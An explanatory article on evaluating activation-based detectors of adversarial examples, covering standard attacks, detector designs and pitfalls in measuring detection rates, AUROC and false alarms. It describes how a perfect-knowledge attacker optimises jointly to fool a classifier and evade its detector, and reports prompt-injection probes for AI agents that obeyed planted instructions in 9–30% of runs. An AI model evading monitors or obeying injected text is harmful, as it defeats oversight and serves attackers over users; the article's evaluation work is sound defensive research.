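# Do activation-based detectors flag adversarial examples from standard attacks, and what does agreement show?

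## Activation-based detectors and the attacks used to test them

An activation-based detector reads a neural network's internal values as the network processes an input, and flags the input if those values look abnormal or suggest an attack. People build these detectors because an ordinary classifier trained to sort images into ten classes will put every image into one of the ten, often with high confidence, even if the image belongs to none of them or someone has tampered with it. The detector runs alongside the classifier and gives the operator a warning in addition to the classification. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) sorts safety monitors for neural networks by whether they read the network's inputs, internal representations or outputs. Activation-based detectors belong to the second group.

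Researchers usually test activation-based detectors on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered on purpose, mostly within a small limit, so that the network gives a wrong answer. They run a published attack on a set of test images, pass both the altered and the unaltered images to the detector, and report how often the flagged images are the altered ones. For language models, the hostile inputs are jailbreaks and injected instructions, but the procedure is much the same. The reported agreement is often very high, but how much it shows depends on the details of both the detector and the attack.

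### What an activation is, and why a wrong answer leaves a trace

A neural network is a stack of layers, and each layer is a row of units, or neurons. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, write the computation in a form that covers most simple networks. Start with the input, $a_0 = x$. Each layer $l$ then computes

$$z_l = W_l^\top a_{l-1} + b_l, \qquad a_l = f_l(z_l),$$

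where $W_l$ and $b_l$ are numbers fixed in training and $f_l$ is a simple function applied to each unit separately, very often one that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. The entries of $a_l$ are the activations of layer $l$. The last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the largest one.

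Any alteration to an image that changes a classifier's label also changes the activations in every layer. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "cat" and a slightly altered copy is labeled "dog". If the two images produced identical activations in any one layer, the activations in every later layer would match too, and so would the label. The difference can be tiny in the early layers, but by the final layer it must be large enough to change which class has the highest logit.

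This argument is sound, but it only shows that the altered cat's activations differ from the original cat's. A detector does not have the original, so it can only compare the altered image's activations with those the network normally produces, for instance on ordinary dogs. The argument does not rule out an altered cat whose activations match those of ordinary dogs. Experiments are needed to determine whether real attacks produce activations that are unusual by this standard.

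### Adversarial examples and their size limit

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples relative to an image $x$ that the classifier correctly puts in class $c$, a distance measure $d$, and a limit $\epsilon$. A valid image $z$ is an adversarial example if $d(x, z) \le \epsilon$ and the classifier puts $z$ in a class other than $c$. An attack is *targeted* when the attacker picks the wrong class in advance and *untargeted* when any wrong class will do.

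The distance is nearly always one of three norms. $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, $L_2$ is the straight-line distance, and $L_0$ is the number of pixels changed. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that none of them perfectly measures what people perceive as similar, but using them by convention makes results comparable.

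Much of this research uses the CIFAR-10 dataset, whose colour images are 32 by 32 pixels. Each image has 3,072 values, stored as whole numbers from 0 to 255 and usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With $\epsilon = 2/255$ in the $L_\infty$ norm, an attacker can change a stored value of 120 to anything from 118 to 122. If the attacker moves every value by the full two steps, most people would not notice the change, which measures about 0.0078 in $L_\infty$, about 0.43 in $L_2$, and 1,024 pixels in $L_0$.

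Such a small change can still matter a great deal, because its effects add up across inputs. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows that if a unit has $n$ inputs with weights of average size $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the unit's weighted sum by $\epsilon m n$. With weights of size 0.1 on all 3,072 values, that shift is about 2.4. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and would typically shift the sum by about 0.04. The adversarial change is some fifty times more effective on this unit because it follows a very specific pattern, which gives a detector some chance of noticing it.

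### The standard attacks

An attacker can fix a limit $\epsilon$ on the size of the change and look for the most damaging change within it, or fix the wrong answer and look for the smallest change that produces it. The second approach goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). The popular attacks use one approach or the other, and the choice matters for detection because the resulting images end up in different places.

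**Fast gradient sign method (FGSM).** The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which tells how much the network's error would grow if each pixel value rose a little. Then every value moves by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $\theta$ the network's parameters and $y$ the correct label. The attack is a single crude step, but in 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used it to raise the error rate of a CIFAR-10 network to 87%, with the network assigning an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels.

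**Projected gradient descent (PGD).** Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as the one-step case of a longer search. The attacker starts at a random point within the limit, takes a small step along the sign of the gradient, pulls back any value that has gone past the limit, recomputes the gradient and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

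with $\alpha$ the step size, $L$ the loss and $\Pi$ the pulling back. (The basic iterative method, or BIM, which turns up in many detector benchmarks, is nearly the same thing without the random start.) For five images from each of two datasets they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points apiece, and the final losses came out tightly clustered, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. PGD has kept its place since: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

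**DeepFool.** Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, look for the nearest boundary between classes. If a two-class classifier were a straight-line function $f(x) = w^\top x + b$, the shortest way across the boundary would be

$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

Real networks are not linear, so the attacker approximates the network with a linear function at the current point, takes the step, and repeats until the label flips. When there are many classes, each step goes towards the closest boundary. The attacker then enlarges the total change by 2% to push the image across the boundary. In the paper's experiments, the resulting changes were about five times smaller on average than those of FGSM, and more than ten times smaller on the large ImageNet images.

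**Carlini-Wagner (CW).** Carlini and Wagner also want the smallest change, but they search for it much harder and can choose how convincing the wrong answer should be. For a target class $t$ the attacker minimises

$$\|x' - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit of class $i$. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit overtakes all the others, and stops falling once the lead reaches $\kappa$ (kappa). At $\kappa = 0$ the image only just counts as the target class, and a larger $\kappa$ buys a more confident mistake at the price of a larger change. A repeated search over $c$ settles the balance between the two terms. The attack made its name by breaking defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The new attack succeeded every time.

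**AutoAttack.** Croce and Hein built AutoAttack out of concern that researchers tune attacks badly when testing their own defences. PGD with a poorly chosen step size, or with the usual loss on a network whose logits are large, can fail and make a weak defence look strong. AutoAttack runs four fixed attacks that need no tuning: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a smallest-change attack called FAB, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients and queries the network up to 5,000 times. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, it brought the measured accuracy under attack below the published figure in all but two cases, and for 13 of them by more than 10%. By 2022, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the RobustBench leaderboard was using it to rank over 120 defences. Croce and Hein recommended it only as a minimum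 test. It was also built to test classifiers, and none of its four attacks is designed to evade a detector.

FGSM and PGD use the whole perturbation budget to make the network as wrong as possible, so their images tend to end up deep inside the wrong class. DeepFool, and CW at $\kappa = 0$, stop just past a boundary, where two classes are nearly tied. A detector that reacts to near-ties would catch images from DeepFool and this version of CW, but could easily miss those from FGSM and PGD. *Learning to Verify* (2026) makes this point about low-compute scores based on the network's confidence, which may miss adversarial inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

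Attacks also differ in which layers best reveal them. *Unity is strength* (2021) compared how well three detectors separated attacked from ordinary images at each layer. The last layer was the most informative for DeepFool, while the second or fourth was usually the most informative for the other attacks. This may help explain why other studies from those years disagree about which layers matter most. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) found the deepest layers most informative. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) traced the vulnerability to the early layers. It also found that training a network to resist attacks largely removes the difference between the activations of attacked and ordinary images, so detection methods that work on undefended networks fail on networks trained this way. No single layer seems to reveal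 adversarial examples across all attacks and networks.

Current papers still choose from the same few attacks. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), for example, tests a detector on PGD, FGSM, AutoAttack and Square Attack. The detector's AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation) ranges from 0.88 for FGSM to 0.98 for PGD.

### Detectors trained on attacks

The most direct way to build a detector is to train it on adversarial examples. In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 to 91.3% accuracy and froze it. They then used one attack to make an adversarial copy of each training image, giving equal numbers of ordinary and altered images. They attached a small network to one of the classifier's intermediate layers and trained it to output the probability that the input was adversarial.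 This detector worked surprisingly well given how faint the alterations were, and it also worked on attacks that were similar to the training attack or weaker. The best layer to attach it to depended on the attack, and was later for DeepFool than for the others.

Detectors are still built this way. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) condenses the activations at several stages of a classifier into short vectors and trains a detector on the relations among these vectors, using PGD to generate the adversarial examples. It aims to solve a practical problem that affects every detector of this type. The detector is trained on one network's activations, and when the operator replaces that network, the new activations no longer mean the same thing.

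A detector of this sort learns whatever separates the altered training images from the unaltered ones. This could be a property that all adversarial examples share or a by-product of the algorithm that altered the images, and training does not distinguish between the two. FGSM, for example, changes every pixel value by exactly the same amount, and a detector could learn to recognize that.

### Detectors fitted to ordinary data

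The alternative is to describe what normal activations look like and flag departures, without using any attacks at all. The best-known score of this kind is the Mahalanobis distance, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, applied to activations. Write $f(x)$ for the activations of a chosen layer. From the training images, compute the mean activation vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class $c$, and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the activations ordinarily vary around their class means and how they vary together. The score of a new input is

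$$M(x) = \max_c \; -\big(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x) - \hat\mu_c\big).$$

The score $M$ is minus the squared distance to the nearest class, so a low $M$ is suspicious. The matrix $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ scales each deviation relative to the usual spread. Suppose one activation normally varies with a standard deviation of 1 and another, independently, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A deviation of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the squared distance in the first activation and 25 in the second. An attack that disturbs directions in which ordinary images hardly vary will therefore stand out even if the disturbance is small in absolute terms.

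In practice, the Mahalanobis detector still needs some attacked samples. Lee and colleagues compute a score at every layer and combine the scores in a weighted sum, choosing the weights by training a small classifier on validation samples. When the task is to detect attacks, those samples must include attacked ones. They report that FGSM samples alone are enough for the detector to also catch BIM, DeepFool and CW. The detector relies on attacked samples much less than that of Metzen and colleagues does, but this reliance is easy to overlook when a paper describes the detector as fitted to ordinary data.

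Box monitors are simpler and use only ordinary data. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) records the lowest and highest values that each unit in a layer takes on correctly classified training images of each class. These ranges form a box for each class. When the network classifies a new input, the monitor checks whether the activations lie inside the predicted class's box and flags the input if they don't. In the paper's worked example, with two units and two classes, the first class's box spans 0 to 0.04 on the first unit and 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. The second class's box spans 0.3 to 0.52 and 0.45 to 0.51. An input with activations (0.2, 0.4) lies outside both boxes, so the monitor flags it whichever class the network predicts. An input at (0.02, 0.3) lies inside the first class's box, so the monitor flags it only if the network predicts the second class.

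A single box can contain a lot of empty space, so Henzinger and colleagues first group each class's activations into clusters and give each cluster its own box. Operators can also enlarge the boxes, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. By construction, the monitor never flags an image from its own training data. But it passes any input that lands inside the right box, so they suggest running another method in parallel to catch the cases it misses.

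*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, by Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, describes a monitor that stores patterns of neuron activation from the training data and warns when a new input produces nothing similar. Hashemi and colleagues describe a range-based detector that uses an interval containing about 95% of each unit's values instead of the full range, so that one outlying training image cannot widen the interval. The detector then combines the units' results by vote.

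Most of these monitors were not designed to detect attacks. Box monitors target images of classes the network was not trained on, and Cheng and colleagues' monitor targets ordinary misclassifications. Of the sixteen monitoring methods that Schotschneider and colleagues tabulate, seven read the activations of the monitored network. The events listed for those seven are unfamiliar inputs, missed objects and corrupted data, not adversarial inputs. The same survey nonetheless rates the monitoring of internal representations as the strongest of its three approaches against adversarial attacks. That rating is plausible, since an attack may well produce unfamiliar activations. But a flag from such a detector means only that the input is unlike the training data, which is also true of many harmless inputs.

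### What the attacker knows

So far we have assumed that the attacker tries to fool only the classifier. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study of ten detectors, distinguishes three levels of knowledge an attacker may have about the detector, and later work has largely used the same levels.

A *zero-knowledge* attacker does not know that a detector exists. The attack targets only the classifier, so any adversarial example that also evades the detector does so by chance.

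A *limited-knowledge* attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The attacker can instead train a substitute on similar data and create adversarial examples that defeat it. These may also defeat the real detector, because adversarial examples made for one network often work on another.

A *perfect-knowledge* attacker has the detector's parameters as well, and can search directly for an input that fools the classifier and the detector together. Metzen and colleagues had already written down such an attack against their own detector. In place of the classifier's loss alone, the attacker increases the mixture

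$$(1-\sigma)\, J_{\mathrm{cls}}(x, y) + \sigma\, J_{\mathrm{det}}(x, 1),$$

where $J_{\mathrm{cls}}$ measures how wrong the classifier is, $J_{\mathrm{det}}(x,1)$ measures how far the detector is from calling the input adversarial, and $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much effort goes into evasion. The change to the attack is small. The gradient now carries information about the detector, and each step can move away from whatever the detector reacts to.

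The zero-knowledge test is the easiest for a detector to pass. Carlini and Wagner remark that any detector should pass it, and that one that fails it will also fail the other two tests. Passing it does not imply that a detector will pass the others. FGSM, PGD, DeepFool, CW and AutoAttack are all zero-knowledge attacks on a detector when they are run against the classifier with their usual settings, however strong they are against the classifier. Some recent work goes further, such as that of Vashagh and Razavi-Far, who train on ordinary PGD but run their final tests with attacks that target the classifier and detector jointly.

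Carlini and Wagner asked which properties are intrinsic to adversarial examples and which result only from the attacks in use. A detector's high score on a standard benchmark does not answer that question. The detector may have found something that every adversarial example must have, a by-product of the PGD attack, or a general unfamiliarity that attacked images share with blurred photographs and new kinds of object. In all three cases, its flags would match the attacks in the test set, so agreement does not show which of these the detector found.

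## How agreement between flags and attacks is measured

To measure agreement, researchers must first decide which inputs the detector should flag. These could be all attempted attacks, only the attacks that fool the network, all altered inputs whether or not an attacker was responsible, or all inputs that the network gets wrong. This choice affects both the detection rate, which is the share of those inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of all other inputs that it flags.

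### What counts as a correct flag

A hypothetical test shows how much difference this makes. An attacker alters 1,250 images, and 1,000 of them fool the classifier. The detector flags 900 of the 1,000 successful attacks and 50 of the 250 failed ones. The test also includes 1,000 clean images. The detector flags 30 of the 900 that the classifier gets right and 20 of the 100 that it gets wrong.

| The detector should flag | Number of such inputs | Flags among them | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
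|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (failed ones dropped) | 1,000 | 900 | 90% | 5% |
| Attempted attacks | 1,250 | 950 | 76% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 1,100 | 920 | 84% | 7% |

Suppose we add 250 photographs with harmless camera noise and the detector flags 100 of them. Those flags are correct if the detector is meant to find alterations of any kind, but if it is meant to find attempted attacks, they are false alarms and raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 12%.

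Real detectors also flag successful and failed attacks at very different rates. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) tests a detector that compares the network's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colour levels. The detector uses outputs rather than inner activations, but the counting problem is the same. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, it flagged 98% of successful attacks, 20% of failed ones and 4% of clean images. Roughly 85% of the attacks succeeded, so the detection rate over all attempts would be about 87%. The paper describes flags on failed attacks as useful early warning, but excludes failed attacks from its headline detection rate and AUROC.

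Other papers differ on whether to include attacks that fail to fool the classifier, sometimes within the same paper. *Detect and Defense Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2021) kept only successfully attacked images and reported an AUROC above 0.997. Metzen and colleagues made one altered copy of every test image and kept it whether or not it fooled the classifier, but they dropped the failures when they tested their detector-aware attack. An attack aimed only at evading the detector can do so by leaving the image unchanged, which does not fool the classifier.

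An operator who wants to know whether an attacker is at work should count attempts, while one who wants to prevent harm should count the attacks that get through. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2018) argues that an attack on a system with a detector succeeds only if it changes the prediction and also evades detection. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) therefore reports an "undetected rate", the share of all attempts that do both. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) computes the same quantity by multiplying the miss rate by the attack's success rate. In the invented test this is 10% of 80%, or 8%.

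The undetected rate is also flawed, because a weak attack lowers it. In *Feature Squeezing*, FGSM fooled the MNIST classifier only 46% of the time, so a detector that never flagged anything would have had an undetected rate of 46%.

In *Hack The Box*, Hajj Ibrahim and Nassar (2021) ran standard attacks against the box monitors of Henzinger and colleagues, which are built to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They called it a puzzling question whether adversarial examples should count as unfamiliar. An adversarial image is nearly identical to a familiar original, so a novelty monitor might reasonably accept it. They counted the attacks that fooled the classifier and also passed the monitor, because a rejection by the monitor still defeats the attack.

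The same choice arises with language models. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, study probes (small classifiers trained on a network's activations) that look for instructions an attacker has planted in material an AI agent reads. They count an input as an attack if the agent has just read planted text, whether or not it obeys. The agents obeyed in only 9–30% of runs, depending on the model, so most of the attacks in the test had failed. In applications not seen in training, most of the attacks that their own probe missed were ones the agent ignored anyway, so a detection rate over all attacks would understate the protection the probe gave.

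### The two-by-two table

Take successful attacks as the inputs to flag and drop the failures. The invented test then fits in four cells.

| | Adversarial | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 (true positives, TP) | 50 (false positives, FP) | 950 |
| Not flagged | 100 (false negatives, FN) | 950 (true negatives, TN) | 1,050 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Four common measures come straight from these counts:

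$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = 0.90, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = 0.05,$$

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = 0.947, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+FP+FN+TN} = 0.925.$$

Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are adversarial. Accuracy is the share of all inputs on which flag and label agree. When a set has as many adversarial inputs as clean ones, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean inputs not flagged. Metzen and colleagues report this accuracy as "detectability".

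Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms, which can have very different consequences. Carlini and Wagner point out that a detector with 60% accuracy can be useful or useless. On a balanced set, a detector that catches a fifth of attacks and never raises a false alarm has 60% accuracy, and could be well worth having. A detector that catches 60% of attacks and flags 40% of clean inputs has the same accuracy. Carlini and Wagner found something close to this second, bad case when they tested two detectors on CIFAR-10, where catching 70% of attacks meant flagging 40% of clean images, an accuracy of 65%.

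The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here "flagged" and "adversarial":

$$\phi = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}.$$

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no association and −1 for perfect disagreement. Machine-learning papers usually call it the Matthews correlation coefficient, after a 1975 paper, but *The Dutch Draw* (2022) notes that Yule had introduced the identical formula in 1912. It is undefined if the detector flags everything or nothing. For the table above,

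$$\phi = \frac{900 \cdot 950 - 50 \cdot 100}{\sqrt{950 \cdot 1{,}000 \cdot 1{,}000 \cdot 1{,}050}} \approx 0.85.$$

### When attacks are rare

Half of the inputs in this test are attacks, which is almost never true of a system in use. If one input in 1,000 is an attack and the detector is unchanged, a million inputs contain 1,000 attacks and 999,000 clean inputs. The detector catches 900 of the attacks, as before, and flags 5% of the clean inputs, which is 49,950, so under 2% of its 50,850 flags are attacks.

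The detection rate and false alarm rate have not moved, because each describes only one column of the table. *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias* (2021) makes this point and adds that such rates give only a partial picture for the same reason. To get precision, one has to bring in the base rate $\pi$, the share of all inputs that are adversarial. With $d$ for the detection rate and $f$ for the false alarm rate,

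$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Phi falls too, from 0.85 to about 0.12. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) rearranges the formula so that the reason is visible. If $q = \pi d + (1-\pi) f$ is the share of all inputs that the detector flags, then

$$\phi = (d - f)\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}.$$

The factor $d - f$ is 0.85 in both cases. In the balanced test, the square root is almost exactly 1 because the detector flags about as many inputs as there are attacks. When attacks are rare, it flags about fifty times as many inputs as there are attacks, and the square root drops to 0.14. Even if the detector caught every attack, phi would still be only 0.14. Cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% while still catching 90% of attacks would raise phi to 0.65.

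*Asymptotic Properties of Matthews Correlation Coefficient* (2024) describes phi as a balanced measure even when one class is much larger than the other. This is fair in that getting the common class right raises phi only a little, whereas it raises accuracy a lot. When attacks are rare, the detector's accuracy is 95%, but a detector that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. However, two phi values are comparable only at the same base rate, so a phi of 0.85 from a balanced benchmark is a poor guide to the phi that an operator would see.

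How much low precision matters depends on what happens after a flag. In the design that Kale and Vishwanath study, a flag only sends the text to a slower second check. They assume that 1% of what an agent reads carries an attack, which they say is close to the measured rate for résumés and higher than the rate for web pages. With its default threshold, a probe trained the usual way sent a median of 315,000 out of every million items to the second check in applications it had been trained on. Only 10,000 of the million were attacks, so at most about 3% of the flags could be correct. At one second per check, the flagged items would take about 88 hours to check, which is slow but feasible. If every flag blocked the user's work instead, the probe would be too disruptive to use.

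### AUROC and the detection rate at few false alarms

All the measures so far depend on a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under it. As *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images* (2016) explains, this area is also the probability that a random adversarial example gets a higher score than a random clean one. AUROC is convenient for comparing detectors because it needs no threshold and doesn't change with the base rate.

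The four counts in the table do not determine it. They give one point on the curve, and curves through that point can have any area from 0.855 to 0.995. To get a single number, suppose that the scores of clean images follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and that the scores of adversarial images follow the same curve shifted up by 2.93. The threshold that flags 5% of clean images then catches 90% of attacks, as in the example, and the AUROC is 0.98. The same detector at stricter thresholds, with one attack per 1,000 inputs, does this:

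| False alarm rate | Detection rate | True flags per million inputs | False flags per million inputs | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 900 | 49,950 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 73% | 726 | 9,990 | 6.8% |
| 0.1% | 43% | 435 | 999 | 30% |
| 0.01% | 21% | 214 | 100 | 68% |

This detector has an AUROC of 0.98, but it misses almost four in five attacks if the operator can tolerate only one false alarm per 10,000 clean inputs. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) cites experts on anti-virus software who put the tolerable rate at about one in 10,000 or lower. The paper criticizes AUROC for weighing all thresholds equally, though most of them are far from any that an operator would use.

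AUROC can be high even when the top of the ranking contains no attacks. *A baseline for unsupervised advanced persistent threat detection in system-level provenance* (2019), a paper on finding intruders in records of computer activity, gives the example of 200,000 processes ranked by suspicion, with every attack between rank 900 and rank 1,000. The AUROC is over 0.995, but an analyst would have to go through about 900 harmless processes before reaching the first attack. AUROC can also understate how useful a ranking is. If half of the attacks are in the top ten and the other half are at rank 100,000, the AUROC is only about 0.75, although the top of the list is very valuable. One detector of adversarial images, discussed below, keeps an AUROC above 0.8 while missing most attacks.

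*Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026), which tests a tampering detector for a surgical robot, uses AUROC for its comparisons but warns that it "is not a deployment figure". The monitor makes a decision every 227 milliseconds, or 15,850 per hour of surgery. A 5% false alarm rate would mean almost 800 false alarms an hour, and a rate of one in 10,000 would still mean one or two. Carlini and Wagner ask people who propose detectors to report the detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1%, which I think is sensible.

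### Images and their altered copies

In most tests the adversarial images are altered copies of the clean ones, so an image and its copy are not independent. This can distort results in several ways.

If a clean image is in the detector's training data and its altered copy is in the test set, the detector may be recognising the picture rather than the attack. *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier* (2022) avoids this by training on 8,000 clean images and their altered copies, and testing on a separate 2,000 images and their altered copies. For the same reason, Kale and Vishwanath exclude from their test set any attacked conversation whose "clean twin", the same conversation without the planted text, may have been used in training.

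The result also depends on whether the test compares each copy with its own original or with clean images in general. Suppose an attack raises every image's score by 0.1, while scores vary across images with a standard deviation of 1. Every copy then outscores its own original, which looks like perfect detection, but a random copy outscores a random clean image only 53% of the time. The relevant figure is 53%, because a detector in use doesn't have the original for comparison. Metzen and colleagues avoid this problem by shuffling originals and copies together and having the detector classify each one separately.

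Several altered versions of one image provide less information than the same number of different images. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) tested 6,000 adversarial images, made by altering each of 1,000 originals in six ways. If the flags on versions of the same image had a correlation of 0.5, six versions would count as $6/(1 + 5 \times 0.5) \approx 1.7$ independent images, and all 6,000 as about 1,700.

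With only one copy per image, pairing has little effect on the error of the gap $d - f$. Let $b$ be the share of pairs in which the detector flags only the copy and $c$ the share in which it flags only the original. With $n$ pairs, the standard error of the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

If the 1,000 clean images in the example are the originals of the 1,000 adversarial ones, the standard error of the difference between the two flag rates is 1.17 percentage points when flags on an original and its copy are unrelated. It is 1.13 points when the detector also flags the copy of every original it flags. In the second case, 50 of the 900 detections would have happened without any attack. Papers that report only totals don't show how many detections are of this kind.

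### Thresholds chosen on the test attacks

Choosing the threshold that gives the best result on the attacks in the test overstates how well the detector will work in use, where the attack isn't known in advance. The earlier of the two practices in the feature-squeezing work was a milder version of this. In the paper on Carlini-Wagner examples, the threshold was the one with the highest accuracy on training data that was half adversarial and contained the same kinds of attack as the validation data. This tunes the detector to known attacks, and it also sets the wrong trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms when attacks are rare. In the bell-curve example, using the most accurate threshold on a balanced set raises accuracy by only 0.3 points, but it increases false alarms from about 50,000 to 72,000 per million inputs, a rate of 7.2%.

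*Feature Squeezing* sets the threshold using only clean images, so that no more than 5% of them exceed it. On new clean images, the false alarm rate was 4.0% for MNIST, 4.9% for CIFAR-10 and 8.3% for ImageNet, so even this target needs checking on new data. The attacks still had some influence on the choice of detector, because the paper tried several combinations of image simplifications and reported the one with the best detection across all the attacks.

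False alarm rates can also depend on the attack. The 2021 review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* re-ran eight detectors and trained some of them separately for each attack. One of these measures how an input's activations are spaced relative to their neighbours. On CIFAR-10, its false alarm rate ranged from zero to almost 25%, depending on the attack used in training. Its detection rates for different attacks should therefore be compared only alongside the matching false alarm rates.

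Newer work on language models is more careful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold on validation data that deliberately differed from the test data, and they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They also trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one that did best in validation. The best of the 100 on the test data was often much better than the one they kept. Researchers who selected a probe by its test results would report that better figure, but an operator could not count on getting it.

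### Sampling error, and what it leaves out

A rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent inputs is an estimate with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and its 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side. In the example, the detection rate of 90% on 1,000 attacks has an interval of about 88% to 92%, and the false alarm rate of 5% has an interval of about 3.6% to 6.4%. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, even the narrow interval for the false alarm rate means that precision could be anywhere from 1.4% to 2.4%.

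The formula fails when a test finds no errors, because it gives a standard error of zero. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no miss in $n$ independent attacks is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving gives $p \approx 3/n$, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", a detector that misses none of $n$ attacks could still have a miss rate as high as about $3/n$.

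*Feature Squeezing* reports many detection rates of 1.000, each based on about 50 images or fewer. One of these is for FGSM on MNIST, where the other rates in the same column, such as 0.615 and 0.731, match 16 and 19 out of 26. If the 1.000 also comes from 26 images, it is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 11%.

The rule also applies to false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes a detector that raised no false alarms in any test, and so reports only detection rates. If a test used 1,000 clean images, finding no false alarms would rule out only rates above 0.3%. That would still allow about 3,000 false alarms per million inputs, three times the number of attacks in the example. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean inputs with no false alarms.

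None of these intervals accounts for random variation between training runs. When Kramár and colleagues resampled from their 100 training runs per design, two of their best designs were almost even, with one ahead 51% of the time. Many of their error bars also overlap, and they advise caution about the ranking.

The most important limit of a confidence interval is that it applies only to new images attacked by the same method with the same settings. It is valid only if the images are roughly a random sample from a larger pool. The standard attacks are not a random sample of all possible attacks, and adding more images does not change that.

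In the review of eight detectors, one detector's results varied widely between attacks and between settings of the same attack. This detector models normal activations in each layer and uses no attacks in training, and its false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 10% throughout. It caught 100% of PGD images with an $L_\infty$ limit of 16/255, 44% of FGSM images with a limit of 8/255, and 87% of FGSM images with a limit of 32/255. With 1,000 images per attack, the interval around 44% would run from about 41% to 47%, far below the 87% for the same attack at a different setting. Such an interval also doesn't bound the worst-case error, which is the error against the best attack that the rules allow.

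## Benchmarks that test a detector on a fixed set of attacks

Most papers that propose a detector test it on a short, fixed list of published attacks and report a score for each. These attacks are usually not designed to evade the detector.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (April 2026) tested its detector on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier, using the CIFAR-10 dataset. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.982 for PGD, 0.972 for AutoAttack, 0.888 for Square Attack and 0.880 for FGSM. FGSM was the hardest to detect even though it is the crudest of the four attacks.

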